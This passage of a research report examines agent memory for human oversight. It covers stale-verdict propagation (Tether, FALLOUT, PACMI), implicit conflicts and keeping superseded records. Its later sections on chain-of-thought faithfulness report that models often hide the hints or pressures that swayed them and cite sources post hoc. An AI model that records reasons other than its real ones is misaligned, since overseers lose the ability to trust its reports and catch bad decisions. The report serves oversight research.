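| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 / 14.9 / 20.2 | 38.3 / 46.3 / 97.5 | 5.5 / 4.0 / 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0 / 16.8 / 23.0 | 44.3 / 76.0 / 94.3 | 4.8 / 8.3 / 71.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 / 28.3 / 31.2 | 39.8 / 91.7 / 98.3 | 4.8 / 8.3 / 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 / 12.3 / 15.7 | 39.5 / 70.8 / 97.0 | 5.2 / 6.5 / 71.5 |
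| GPT-4o | 16.1 / 24.2 / 34.8 | 40.0 / 95.0 / 97.8 | 6.0 / 13.0 / 73.8 |

*Grounded Continuation* highlights a rise in single-hop accuracy on FactConsolidation from 0.46–0.95 with retrieval to 0.94–0.98 with the record. The models alone scored between 0.38 and 0.44, though GPT-4o's scores in that condition come from the shortest text only. The record helped the weakest model most and GPT-4o least, because retrieval had already brought GPT-4o to 0.95.

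A further experiment showed that most of the large improvement on multi-hop questions came from finding the right chain of facts rather than from removing outdated ones. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o-mini answered 6.5% of these questions correctly. Limiting the same search program to current facts raised the score to 22.8%. The score reached 71.5% when the software also followed the links from one fact to the next, for example from a person to a spouse and from the spouse to a place of death. On single-hop questions, removing outdated facts was enough to raise the score from 70.8% to 98.0%.

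Even a perfect system would have missed some multi-hop questions, because in 61 of the 400, the benchmark's expected answer depends on a fact that the text had already replaced.

Scores on ReviseQA stayed low even with a record of the premises that the conclusion currently rested on. GPT-4o got all seven edits right in 34.8% of scenarios. Many of the remaining errors are probably errors of logic, which a list of premises can't prevent. The scoring is also strict, since a model that answered 86% of the edits correctly, with independent errors, would get all seven right only about 35% of the time.

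### Results when a model extracts the updates

Real conversations don't come with a structured list of changes, so the developers repeated the tests with GPT-4o as the Interpreter, working from the text alone. On ReviseQA, accuracy after two edits and after seven edits was within 2.3 percentage points of the earlier results for all five models. GPT-4o recorded a removal for all but six of 4,361 edits that removed a premise the conclusion depended on. On the two shorter FactConsolidation texts, the scores of the three models tested changed by at most 1.5 points.

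The two benchmarks make this step easy, because ReviseQA labels its edits and FactConsolidation numbers its facts. People are less explicit. The developers wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure, and asked several models to name the operations in each turn. Claude Sonnet 4, given full definitions and a summary of the current record, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. On the four turns where a claim's standing changed or a new possibility came up, it did so only 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 50% of the time. Getting these turns right matters most in a system for overseers, because an operator's correction would be one of them.

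The developers also tested the system on BEAM, a benchmark of 20 long conversations on many subjects. When a question depended on something the speakers had later revised, answers based on the extracted record scored 0.249 on average, compared with 0.202 for retrieval. When nothing had changed, the scores were 0.347 and 0.353 respectively. The benefit for revised information was much smaller than on FactConsolidation.

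Extraction also uses extra tokens at the start. For the shortest FactConsolidation text, the Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to build the record. Later prompts were much shorter than the full text, so after about 16 questions the system had saved as many tokens as it had used to build the record.

### Whether stronger models still need the record

Claude Sonnet 4 and all five models that answered questions in these experiments are old. GPT-5.2 and the other models in Xu and colleagues' pilot are more recent, but none of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably score much higher on their own, especially on short texts with explicit corrections.

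One result suggests that a capable model can do the software's part of the work. The developers gave GPT-4o 64 cases with the dependencies already written out and asked which steps a withdrawn premise would affect. When it saw only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, it got all 64 exactly right. When it saw the full record of 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one extra step in each of the other three. Following recorded links is thus easy even for an old model, but someone or something still has to record them correctly.

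The ReviseQA results give less support to the idea that the record will become unnecessary. Over seven edits, the record's advantage over retrieval was 10.6 points for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, and 5.3 points for the smallest. Results from five old models can't establish a trend, but unlike on single-hop questions, the advantage did not shrink as model ability increased.

The record would be useful to an overseer even if the model always answered correctly. Suppose a strong model replies to the operator's message with "Do not pay this invoice." That is the right answer, but the overseer cannot learn from it whether the delivery check still stands or which other payments relied on the same registry entry. If the links are correct, the affected set of A1 lists those payments.

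## Whether stored conclusions are withdrawn across sessions

A correction and the conclusions it affects are usually in the same prompt within one conversation, but often not when the agent's memory lasts for months. Suppose the agent approves Harlow's invoice in March and stores "Harlow: account verified". In May the registry's operator writes that the entry for account 7731 was wrong, and the agent stores that too. When Harlow sends another invoice in June, the runtime searches the memory for entries about Harlow. It finds the March entry but may miss the operator's message, which mentions an account number but no supplier.

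### Failures far from their consequences

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang and colleagues call this problem the non-locality of invalidation. People announce a failure where it happens, but it affects conclusions several steps away. In one of their simulated histories, a user pastes a list of software components. According to the list, the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. The agent runs a verification tool on all three, and the memory records a passing verdict for each. In session 23, the user mentions an advisory that revokes onyx v4. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

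The advisory doesn't mention grouse and the request doesn't mention onyx, so a search based on the request finds the passing verdict for grouse but nothing about the key. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, all true when the agent recorded them, the agent ran no checks and published grouse v2 and two other objects whose support had failed.

Wang and colleagues argue that no model reading such a memory could distinguish a stale verdict from one that still holds. Two memories might differ only in whether they contain a record that the onyx v4 key has failed. If a search about grouse returns the same records from both, and none mentions onyx, the model receives identical prompts and makes the same decision, or chooses with the same probabilities. But grouse should be published if the key is still good and held back if it has failed. The agent can avoid both mistakes only by rerunning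 the check, which it stored the verdict to avoid.

A more capable model would face the same problem, because the missing information is not in its prompt. A larger prompt would help only until the chain of dependencies or the memory outgrew it. But this applies only if the memory returns each record exactly as stored. Software outside the model can search the whole memory and change a verdict before the model reads it.

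### How Tether withdraws a verdict

When a premise fails, the agent cannot see the stored conclusions that depend on it. But when the agent first reaches a conclusion, its premises are usually in the same session, so Tether, the memory system that Wang and colleagues built, records the links between them at that time.

After each session, a language model called the writer receives the transcript and about ten related records from the memory, and adds or updates records. The record of a check names an exact version of an object and has a field called "verified", which is true, false or null. Null means that no passing verdict currently stands. Tether adds a field called "derived_from", which lists the versions that the verdict rests on. After session 1, the memory contains:

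```
grouse v2 | verified: true | derived_from: aspen v3
aspen v3  | verified: true | derived_from: onyx v4
onyx v4   | verified: true | derived_from: (nothing)
```

The writer may lower a verdict when a session gives it reason to, but its instructions forbid it from recording a pass that the verification tool did not return. If the writer follows these instructions, every stored pass comes from the tool, not from the model's own inference.

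Before the agent sees any records, ordinary software that uses no model looks for passing verdicts that no longer stand. It treats a version as suspect if its verdict is false or null, or if a newer version of the same object appears in the memory. It then follows the derived_from links from each passing verdict through the whole memory. If they lead to a suspect version, the software changes the passing verdict to null in the copy that the agent receives. This takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

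In session 23, the writer marks onyx v4 as false. In session 29, the search still returns the record for grouse v2 and nothing about the key, but the verdict is now null. The agent runs the check, finds that grouse no longer passes, and holds it back.

The software recomputes these withdrawals each time and never stores them. In a variant that wrote the nulls into the memory, later writers read values that no session had stated and left more failed objects marked as passing. The agent never sees the links. When Wang and colleagues gave it the upstream records and let it draw its own conclusions, it made more unsafe publications and used 55% more tokens.

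Tether works like a simplified version of Doyle's system, in which each verdict has one justification and depends on every item in it. If the registry and the name check on Harlow's account each supported I1 (the account is Harlow's), Tether would wrongly withdraw I1 when either one failed. The agent would then have to do an extra check, which is much less harmful than paying the wrong account.

### Results on FALLOUT

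To test Tether, Wang and colleagues wrote FALLOUT, a program that generates long histories in which failures occur far from their consequences. The main dataset has 60 simulated worlds from software, scientific research and manufacturing. A language model that doesn't know the purpose of the test plays the user. An agent without memory goes through each history once, so every memory system works from the same conversations. A second agent with the memory then decides whether to publish or hold each of 2,903 objects. It is told to reuse what the memory establishes and check only what remains unsettled.

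A fixed rule determines whether version v of an object passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here own(v) means that nothing has gone wrong with v itself, u₁ to uₙ are the versions v depends on, and ∧ means "and". So if one version fails, every version that depends on it, directly or indirectly, fails too.

Wang and colleagues compared Tether with three published memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, A-Mem links notes on related subjects, and Graphiti keeps a graph of dated facts and retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it. The agent and the writers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

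| Memory | Downstream failures that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None: verify everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all verdicts discarded after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects whose failure was upstream, compared with 844 when it used the same memory without links. With Tether, it also ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

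Without links, unsafe publications rose from 55% one step downstream of the failure to 71% at three or more steps. The agent decided many of these cases from memory, without a check. When its prompt contained nothing about the failed object, it published 645 of 657. When the prompt contained a record about the failure, it still published 199 of 318, so showing the model the failure only partly solved the problem. Even when the writer and the agent could see the entire memory, the agent published 25% of the downstream failures.

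A-Mem and Graphiti had lower rates mostly because the agent repeated its checks. With A-Mem, the prompt named the failed object in more than 99% of the affected cases, but the agent treated the notes as background and checked most objects anyway. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues told the agent to publish anything its memory showed as passing, without checking it. The agent then published 37% of downstream failures with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. Graphiti's rule for retiring facts doesn't help much, because "onyx v4 is revoked" does not contradict "grouse v2 passed".

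Discarding every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, since the agent had to recheck objects that the failure had not affected. FALLOUT probably understates how much extra checking this policy requires, because its failures come late and close together. A company would see new failures all the time, so its agents would verify nearly everything.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to calculate the loss from discarding too much. An agent tracks whether project Quince is complete and whether project Rue has a valid audit receipt. Each is true with probability 1/2, and a joint release requires both. A wrong plan for either project adds a loss of 1/4, and a wrong decision about the release adds 1/2. Then a notice invalidates the receipt. An agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 1/4.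 Withdrawing only the receipt reduces the expected loss to zero. Discarding both records leaves it at 1/8, because half the time the agent repeats finished work on Quince.

Tether also withdraws some verdicts that it should keep. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, always because the memory mentioned a newer version of something they depended on. Rechecking a verdict does not prevent this, because the newer version stays on record and Tether withdraws the verdict again at the next request.

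### Missing links

In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the message that asked for the check, so the writer received both together. It recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true links. Real conversations are less orderly, so Wang and colleagues built a variant with 20 worlds in which the user sometimes stated the dependencies in a separate session.

| When the user stated the dependency | True links recorded | Downstream failures published |
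|---|---|---|
| In the session with the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The last figure comes from few worlds and is imprecise, but the increase is clearly caused by missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the memory held the complete chain of links, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Supplying the true links reduced the overall rate in this variant from 9.1% to 0.2%.

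The writer lost some links because it, too, sees only part of the memory. When the dependency came before the verdict, the writer had to find it again among the records that the search returned. It recorded all 274 links whose dependency was among those records and none of the other 52. When the dependency came later, the writer had to add it to the existing verdict. It left out 74 of the 236 links for which it could see the verdict. It had been instructed to update a verdict when a session changed the verdict's standing, and a newly stated dependency does not change it.

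Longer chains are more vulnerable. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

With p = 0.1 and d = 3, this probability is about 27%. When Wang and colleagues deleted links at random, the rate of unsafe publications was close to this probability multiplied by the rate without any links, or roughly 19% at three steps.

Extra links did far less harm. Adding false links equal to 20% of the true ones doubled the agent's checks on unaffected objects, from 0.15 to 0.30 per object, but did not increase unsafe publications. In the *AutoResearch* ledger, by contrast, false support links led to wrong approvals. Tether treats every link as a requirement, so a false link can only cause a verdict to be withdrawn. A designer who is unsure whether a conclusion needs a premise should therefore record it as needed and accept some unnecessary checks.

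Links also don't help if the writer never records the failure. Of Tether's 15 unsafe publications in the main test, 11 involved objects that had themselves failed. In each case the user had mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, and the writer had not changed the old verdict. Weaker writers make this mistake more often. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether published 30.1% of downstream failures. About half of those cases lacked a link, and in the rest the writer had not recorded the failure. The rate was 11.4% with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

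Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for Go libraries. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, the memory without links published 62% of the downstream failures and Tether published none. When the user only mentioned the advisory, both writers left most of the affected versions marked as passing. Tether still published nothing unsafe downstream, but only because the fixed version of each library was already on record and triggered the rule about newer versions; without that rule, it published 54% of the downstream failures.

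When links may be missing, Wang and colleagues advise an agent that cannot tolerate a single unsafe publication to verify everything. For a company that pays invoices, this could mean checking the account before every large payment and relying on stored approvals only for small ones.

### When the links are given

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, set the problem of missing links aside by supplying them. Each of their 100 test cases has six stored memories. An annotation states that one memory supports a second, and that the agent used the second in reaching a third. New evidence then replaces the first memory. PACMI, their system, follows the links and gives each memory one of four states:

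- Active memories can support current decisions.
- Memories that need verification depend on something that has changed.
- Historical-only memories serve mainly to answer questions about the past.
- Superseded memories contain a value that newer evidence has replaced.

In the payment example, PACMI would mark the registry's claim about the account as superseded, I1 as needing verification, and the decision to pay as historical only. An overseer could learn more from these states than from Tether's null, because they distinguish a claim that newer evidence has replaced from one that has only lost its support. However, PACMI assigns the state by the type of link, so it would retire the decision to pay even if the name check still supported it.

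PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival, a system modelled on A-Mem. The rivals lacked the links, but most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, its accuracy fell to 83%. When Wang, Liu and their co-authors stopped changes from propagating along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

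This result is compatible with the large effect on FALLOUT. PACMI's test had six memories per case and room for five entries in the prompt, so the new evidence reached the model in 98.7% of cases, and the model could usually work out the consequences itself. In FALLOUT, the failure was often missing from the prompt. Propagation matters most in large memories, which PACMI's test did not include.

### Changes that contradict nothing

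Tether and PACMI both work only if someone has stated the dependency, and many dependencies are too obvious for anyone to state. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg at basketball. Nothing in the second remark contradicts the first, but the assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes for now. The paper calls this an implicit conflict. In the simpler type of implicit conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder type, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the broken leg and the cycling.

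Their benchmark has 400 such conflicts inside conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each conflict, the model answers three questions. In the cycling example, it has to say whether the user still cycles to work, respond when the user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan as if they still cycled every day, and suggest a commute for the coming week.

The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in the second kind of question, and they often failed to act on new evidence they had found. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models would probably score higher.

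Some of the expected answers seem too confident for an agent whose overseers want observation and inference kept apart. In one example, a user who is used to living in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user has moved away. A visitor to Arizona could say the same thing, so it would be safer for the agent to store the move as a hypothesis and ask. In another example, a user who talked about cycling later breaks a leg. This updates the earlier remark but doesn't correct it, because the remark was true when the user made it and will probably be true again.

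A derived_from link could not have helped in the broken-leg example, because nobody records that cycling to work depends on having uninjured legs. The system has to look for such dependencies when new information arrives. *TRACE* does this for an agent that leaves a team and returns after its colleagues have changed their plans. It first scans for possible conflicts, then confirms one only if the later evidence shows that the earlier statement can no longer be treated as current.

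In a test on 200 of the harder STALE histories, the scan suggested 5,610 pairs and the second step confirmed 385 of them, or 6.9%. A system that acted on every suggested pair would have withdrawn much sound information. These counts don't show how many real conflicts the scan missed, but when the developers removed the search for implicit conflicts, the share of correct answers with a Qwen model fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. With Gemini 3 Flash, *TRACE* reached 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best of five other methods.

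In one of these histories, a user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. and later takes an evening job at a bookstore that keeps them out past midnight. Their landlord then offers lower rent if they lock the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. When asked directly, an agent with ordinary memory recognised that the bedtime had changed, but it did not apply this to the landlord's offer and instead discussed whether it was safe to step outside at night. With *TRACE*, the agent advised against signing because of the evening shift.

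The second step can also miss a real change. Another user at first preferred familiar places and later described wandering through new neighbourhoods without a plan. *TRACE* did not confirm the conflict, so both remarks stayed in use, and the agent kept appealing to the old preference.

Searching for conflicts takes a lot of computation. CUPMem, a prototype from Chao and colleagues, revises its picture of the user after every session. In a comparison on 60 histories, it answered 80.6% of the questions correctly, against 58.9% for *TRACE*, but it used about 2 million tokens per history, four times as many as *TRACE*. Following recorded links takes far less computation, so a designer could use them wherever someone has stated a dependency and search for conflicts only when a change has serious consequences.

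### Keeping superseded records

An agent is usually better off not seeing a record that newer information has replaced. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this on 74 questions from FactConsolidation, a benchmark of replaced facts. Each prompt contained four statements, numbered from oldest to newest. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly when the prompt held the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the outdated value.

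Part of this effect may come from what the models learned in training, because the outdated values were often true. One prompt, for example, replaced Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. Both models are also small, but the result fits Ding's finding that a corrected statement keeps influencing a model for as long as it is in the prompt.

A system can remove a record from the prompt and still keep it in memory. PACMI's developers compared their system with one that rewrote outdated memories in place. The rewriting system correctly answered every question about the current state but only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the answers. Overseers ask mostly about the past. If someone asks in June why the agent paid Harlow in March, and the memory contains only "account 7731 is not Harlow's", the payment looks reckless. The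 old record shows that the agent had a reply from the registry and no reason to doubt it. Keeping old records also lets a system reverse a withdrawal, as Doyle's does.

Singh (2026), in *DreamBench-SWE*, turns this into a design rule for coding agents. The system never destroys the raw record of a session, including the tool calls, their output and the resulting changes to the code. It may mark memories derived from that record as stale or superseded, or block the agent from retrieving them. Singh tested agents on coding tasks that depended on details from earlier sessions. Agents with no memory completed 21 of 180 runs, those with a verbatim record of events completed 82, and those with both raw records and derived memories completed 83. Adding derived memories made no measurable difference to the agents' success, so a company that can keep only one of the two should keep the raw record.

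### Actions already taken

Withdrawing a belief does not undo what the agent did because of it. If the agent paid Harlow's invoice in March, withdrawing I3 (the invoice may be paid) in May won't bring the money back. A system that deletes the mistaken approval from its history may also delete the only sign that someone needs to recover the payment.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such tidying. They took 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value partway through a task, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They edited the history but left the wrong value saved, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue the task. They measured how many of the next few unfinished items, which usually included the wrong one, ended up correct.

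| History that the model received | Items correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a note that contains no information | 51% |
| With a truthful note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but the note improved results and the rewritten history made them worse than no edit. A likely reason is that the rewritten history presented the item as finished, so the models left it alone. This does not explain most of the loss, which fell on other items. The two edits also differed in apparent source as well as truthfulness, since the note came from a user and the rewritten step appeared to be the agent's own.

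A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, Pakhomov and colleagues kept or removed the change and, separately, set the receipt to report success or failure. The figures are the share of tasks the models went on to complete.

| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
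| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the receipt matched the database. A false report of failure also caused duplicate actions. In tasks where the original change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs with a false failure receipt and in 4% of runs with a true success receipt. In accounts payable, the same mistake would mean paying an invoice twice. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, and a vaguer message might have caused fewer duplicates.

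Pakhomov and colleagues chose the errors and the edits, so their results don't show how often real memory systems cause this kind of damage. But in 393 of the 1,074 original runs that an agent declared complete, the environment still held a wrong value that the agent had saved.

Once A1 (the registry is right) fails for the Harlow payment, the runtime can therefore keep the approval out of later prompts. The transfer is an event, so it has to stay visible, with a note that the grounds for it have failed and that nobody has yet dealt with the consequences. Because I1 may still be true, someone then has to find out who owns account 7731 before asking the bank to reverse anything.

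## Whether the recorded reason is the model's real reason

Systems such as Tether can withdraw the right conclusions only if the recorded links are correct, and the model usually supplies those links. Suppose Harlow's invoice came with an email demanding payment today, and the email's urgent tone made the model approve the invoice. If the model records "the invoice may be paid, because the account is Harlow's and the goods arrived", an overseer won't see from the record that the email affected the decision.

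A justification is adequate if its premises support the conclusion. It is faithful if its premises are what actually produced the conclusion. It can have either property without the other:

| What made the model approve | Reason in the record | Adequate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry's reply and the delivery note | The registry's reply and the delivery note | Yes | Yes |
| The urgent email | The registry's reply and the delivery note | Yes | No |
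| The urgent email | The urgent email | No | Yes |
| The urgent email | An old invoice for the same amount | No | No |

When an agent records its real reason for an action, an overseer can catch a bad one. For example, an overseer who reads "approved because the email was urgent" will stop the payment. The overseer gets no such warning if the agent records a good reason that wasn't the one it acted on.

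Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, made a similar distinction for citations. A model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany may have read this in the document it cites, or it may have known the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which happened. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. This report counts support only towards adequacy, so a record can be faithful even if the reasoning in it is bad.

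People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible reason for what they did instead of observing the real one.

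### Hint tests

To test whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers change something in the prompt and run the model again. In the payment example, they could delete the email and keep everything else. If the model stopped approving the payment, the email had mattered, and a faithful record would have included it.

Most measurements use a version of this called a hint test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then receives the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the hint influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering:

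faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

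Those models are now old, but Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Young also classified the same answers with a keyword search and had a panel of three models judge the unclear cases.

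| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
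| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the results from the keyword search and from Claude Sonnet 4 differed by 43 percentage points. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Young argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) that faithfulness, as researchers currently measure it, is not an objective property of a model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints and a different judge, so the higher score does not show that models have improved.

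According to Claude Sonnet 4, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer. An urgent email from a supplier is more like these hints than like a leaked answer key.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. Some of the gap may arise simply because final answers are short and nobody had asked the models what influenced them. An overseer who sees only the final message, or a summary of the reasoning, may miss an influence that is visible in the full text.

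Models also misstate their reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justified answers that came from an unstated bias, and sometimes took clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers,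 so the text had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

The models also answered each question many times. Among 16 influenced answers from Gemma 3, the probability that at least one acknowledged the professor's opinion was close to 90%. This suggests the model could report the influence but usually left it out. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

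An overseer gets one record, not sixteen, so leaving out the decisive reason is a serious fault whether we call the record unfaithful or incomplete. But the objection does affect how to read the reasons the model lists, because some of them may be real. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information often steers the reasoning as it develops, in which case the text is not just a justification added afterwards. The urgent email could do this by making the agent skip the name check. The agent would then really rely on the registry, as its record states, and the email would explain only why it stopped looking for more evidence.

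*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to locate such effects. Researchers restart the model many times from each of several points in its chain of thought and see where the likely answers begin to shift. This takes far more computation than a hint test, but it can distinguish a hint that changed one early step from a bias that built up gradually.

### Changing the evidence or the reasoning

An agent's record often cites sources, and researchers can test those citations too. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers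 added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9.1 to 14.8% of the claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it did not cite those passages for those claims. The citations that moved had followed matching words, but those that stayed may also have been unfaithful. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better overall. That training rewarded correct answers, which a model can give even when its citations are unfaithful.

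Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents that could take actions such as issuing a refund, and made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash took the action 37 to 45 percentage points less often without the record, but each still took it in 20 to 23 of the 43 tasks. In those runs, something other than the missing record was enough to make the agent act. If such an agent cites a decisive record as its reason, an overseer can't be sure that the agent would have waited without that record.

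When the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 tasks, although this reassurance might be expected to make them act more often. Adding a general note of urgency had no clear effect, so the urgent email in the payment example illustrates a possible failure that these agents did not show.

Researchers can also change the stated reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) treats an agent's answer a as a function of the question q and the reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ:

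a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

The method replaces one step, sₖ, with a step s′ₖ that contradicts it. The agent then writes all the later steps again, marked here with a star, and gives a new answer:

a\* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s\*ₖ₊₁, …, s\*ₙ)

If the agent's reasoning includes "the registry lists the account as Harlow's", an overseer could change it to "the registry lists the account as someone else's" and see whether the agent still pays. A refusal would suggest that the step affected the decision. One changed answer is weak evidence, though, because a model's answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

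Like Spohn's definition of a reason, this kind of test fails when each of two steps supports the conclusion on its own, because changing only one leaves the conclusion in place. Researchers then have to change both at once, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) made such changes to a model's written reasoning in 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household. After special training, the model chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 80.75% when it had to choose directly. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the trained model followed it 28.25% of the time, compared with 81.75% before training. The written reasoning affected the model's choices both before and after training, but much less after. Resisting bad arguments makes a model safer, but it also makes the model's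 written reasons less useful for predicting what it will do.

### A sceptical argument

A sceptic could use these results to argue that the record is of little value:

1. The model writes the record.
2. A model's stated reasons are often not its real ones.
3. Therefore, the record does not show why the agent believes what it believes.

The runtime logs the prompts and the tool results, so the model writes only part of the record. But the model normally supplies the links between statements, as well as the tags that NabaOS checks. The sceptic is right about these links, which are the part of the record meant to explain the agent's conclusions.

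Good evidence shows that stated reasons are often not the real ones, but we can't use it to estimate how often an agent's records are wrong. Hint tests count only answers that a hint has changed, and the hints point to wrong answers. An agent checking an invoice usually has relevant evidence in its prompt, and in many cases that evidence will produce its conclusion. The measured rates also depend on the model, the kind of hint and the judge.

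Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A source that is often wrong can still carry information, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar case, such as a patient who differed in one or two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

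gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The 18 models had gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its reasons that an outsider lacks.

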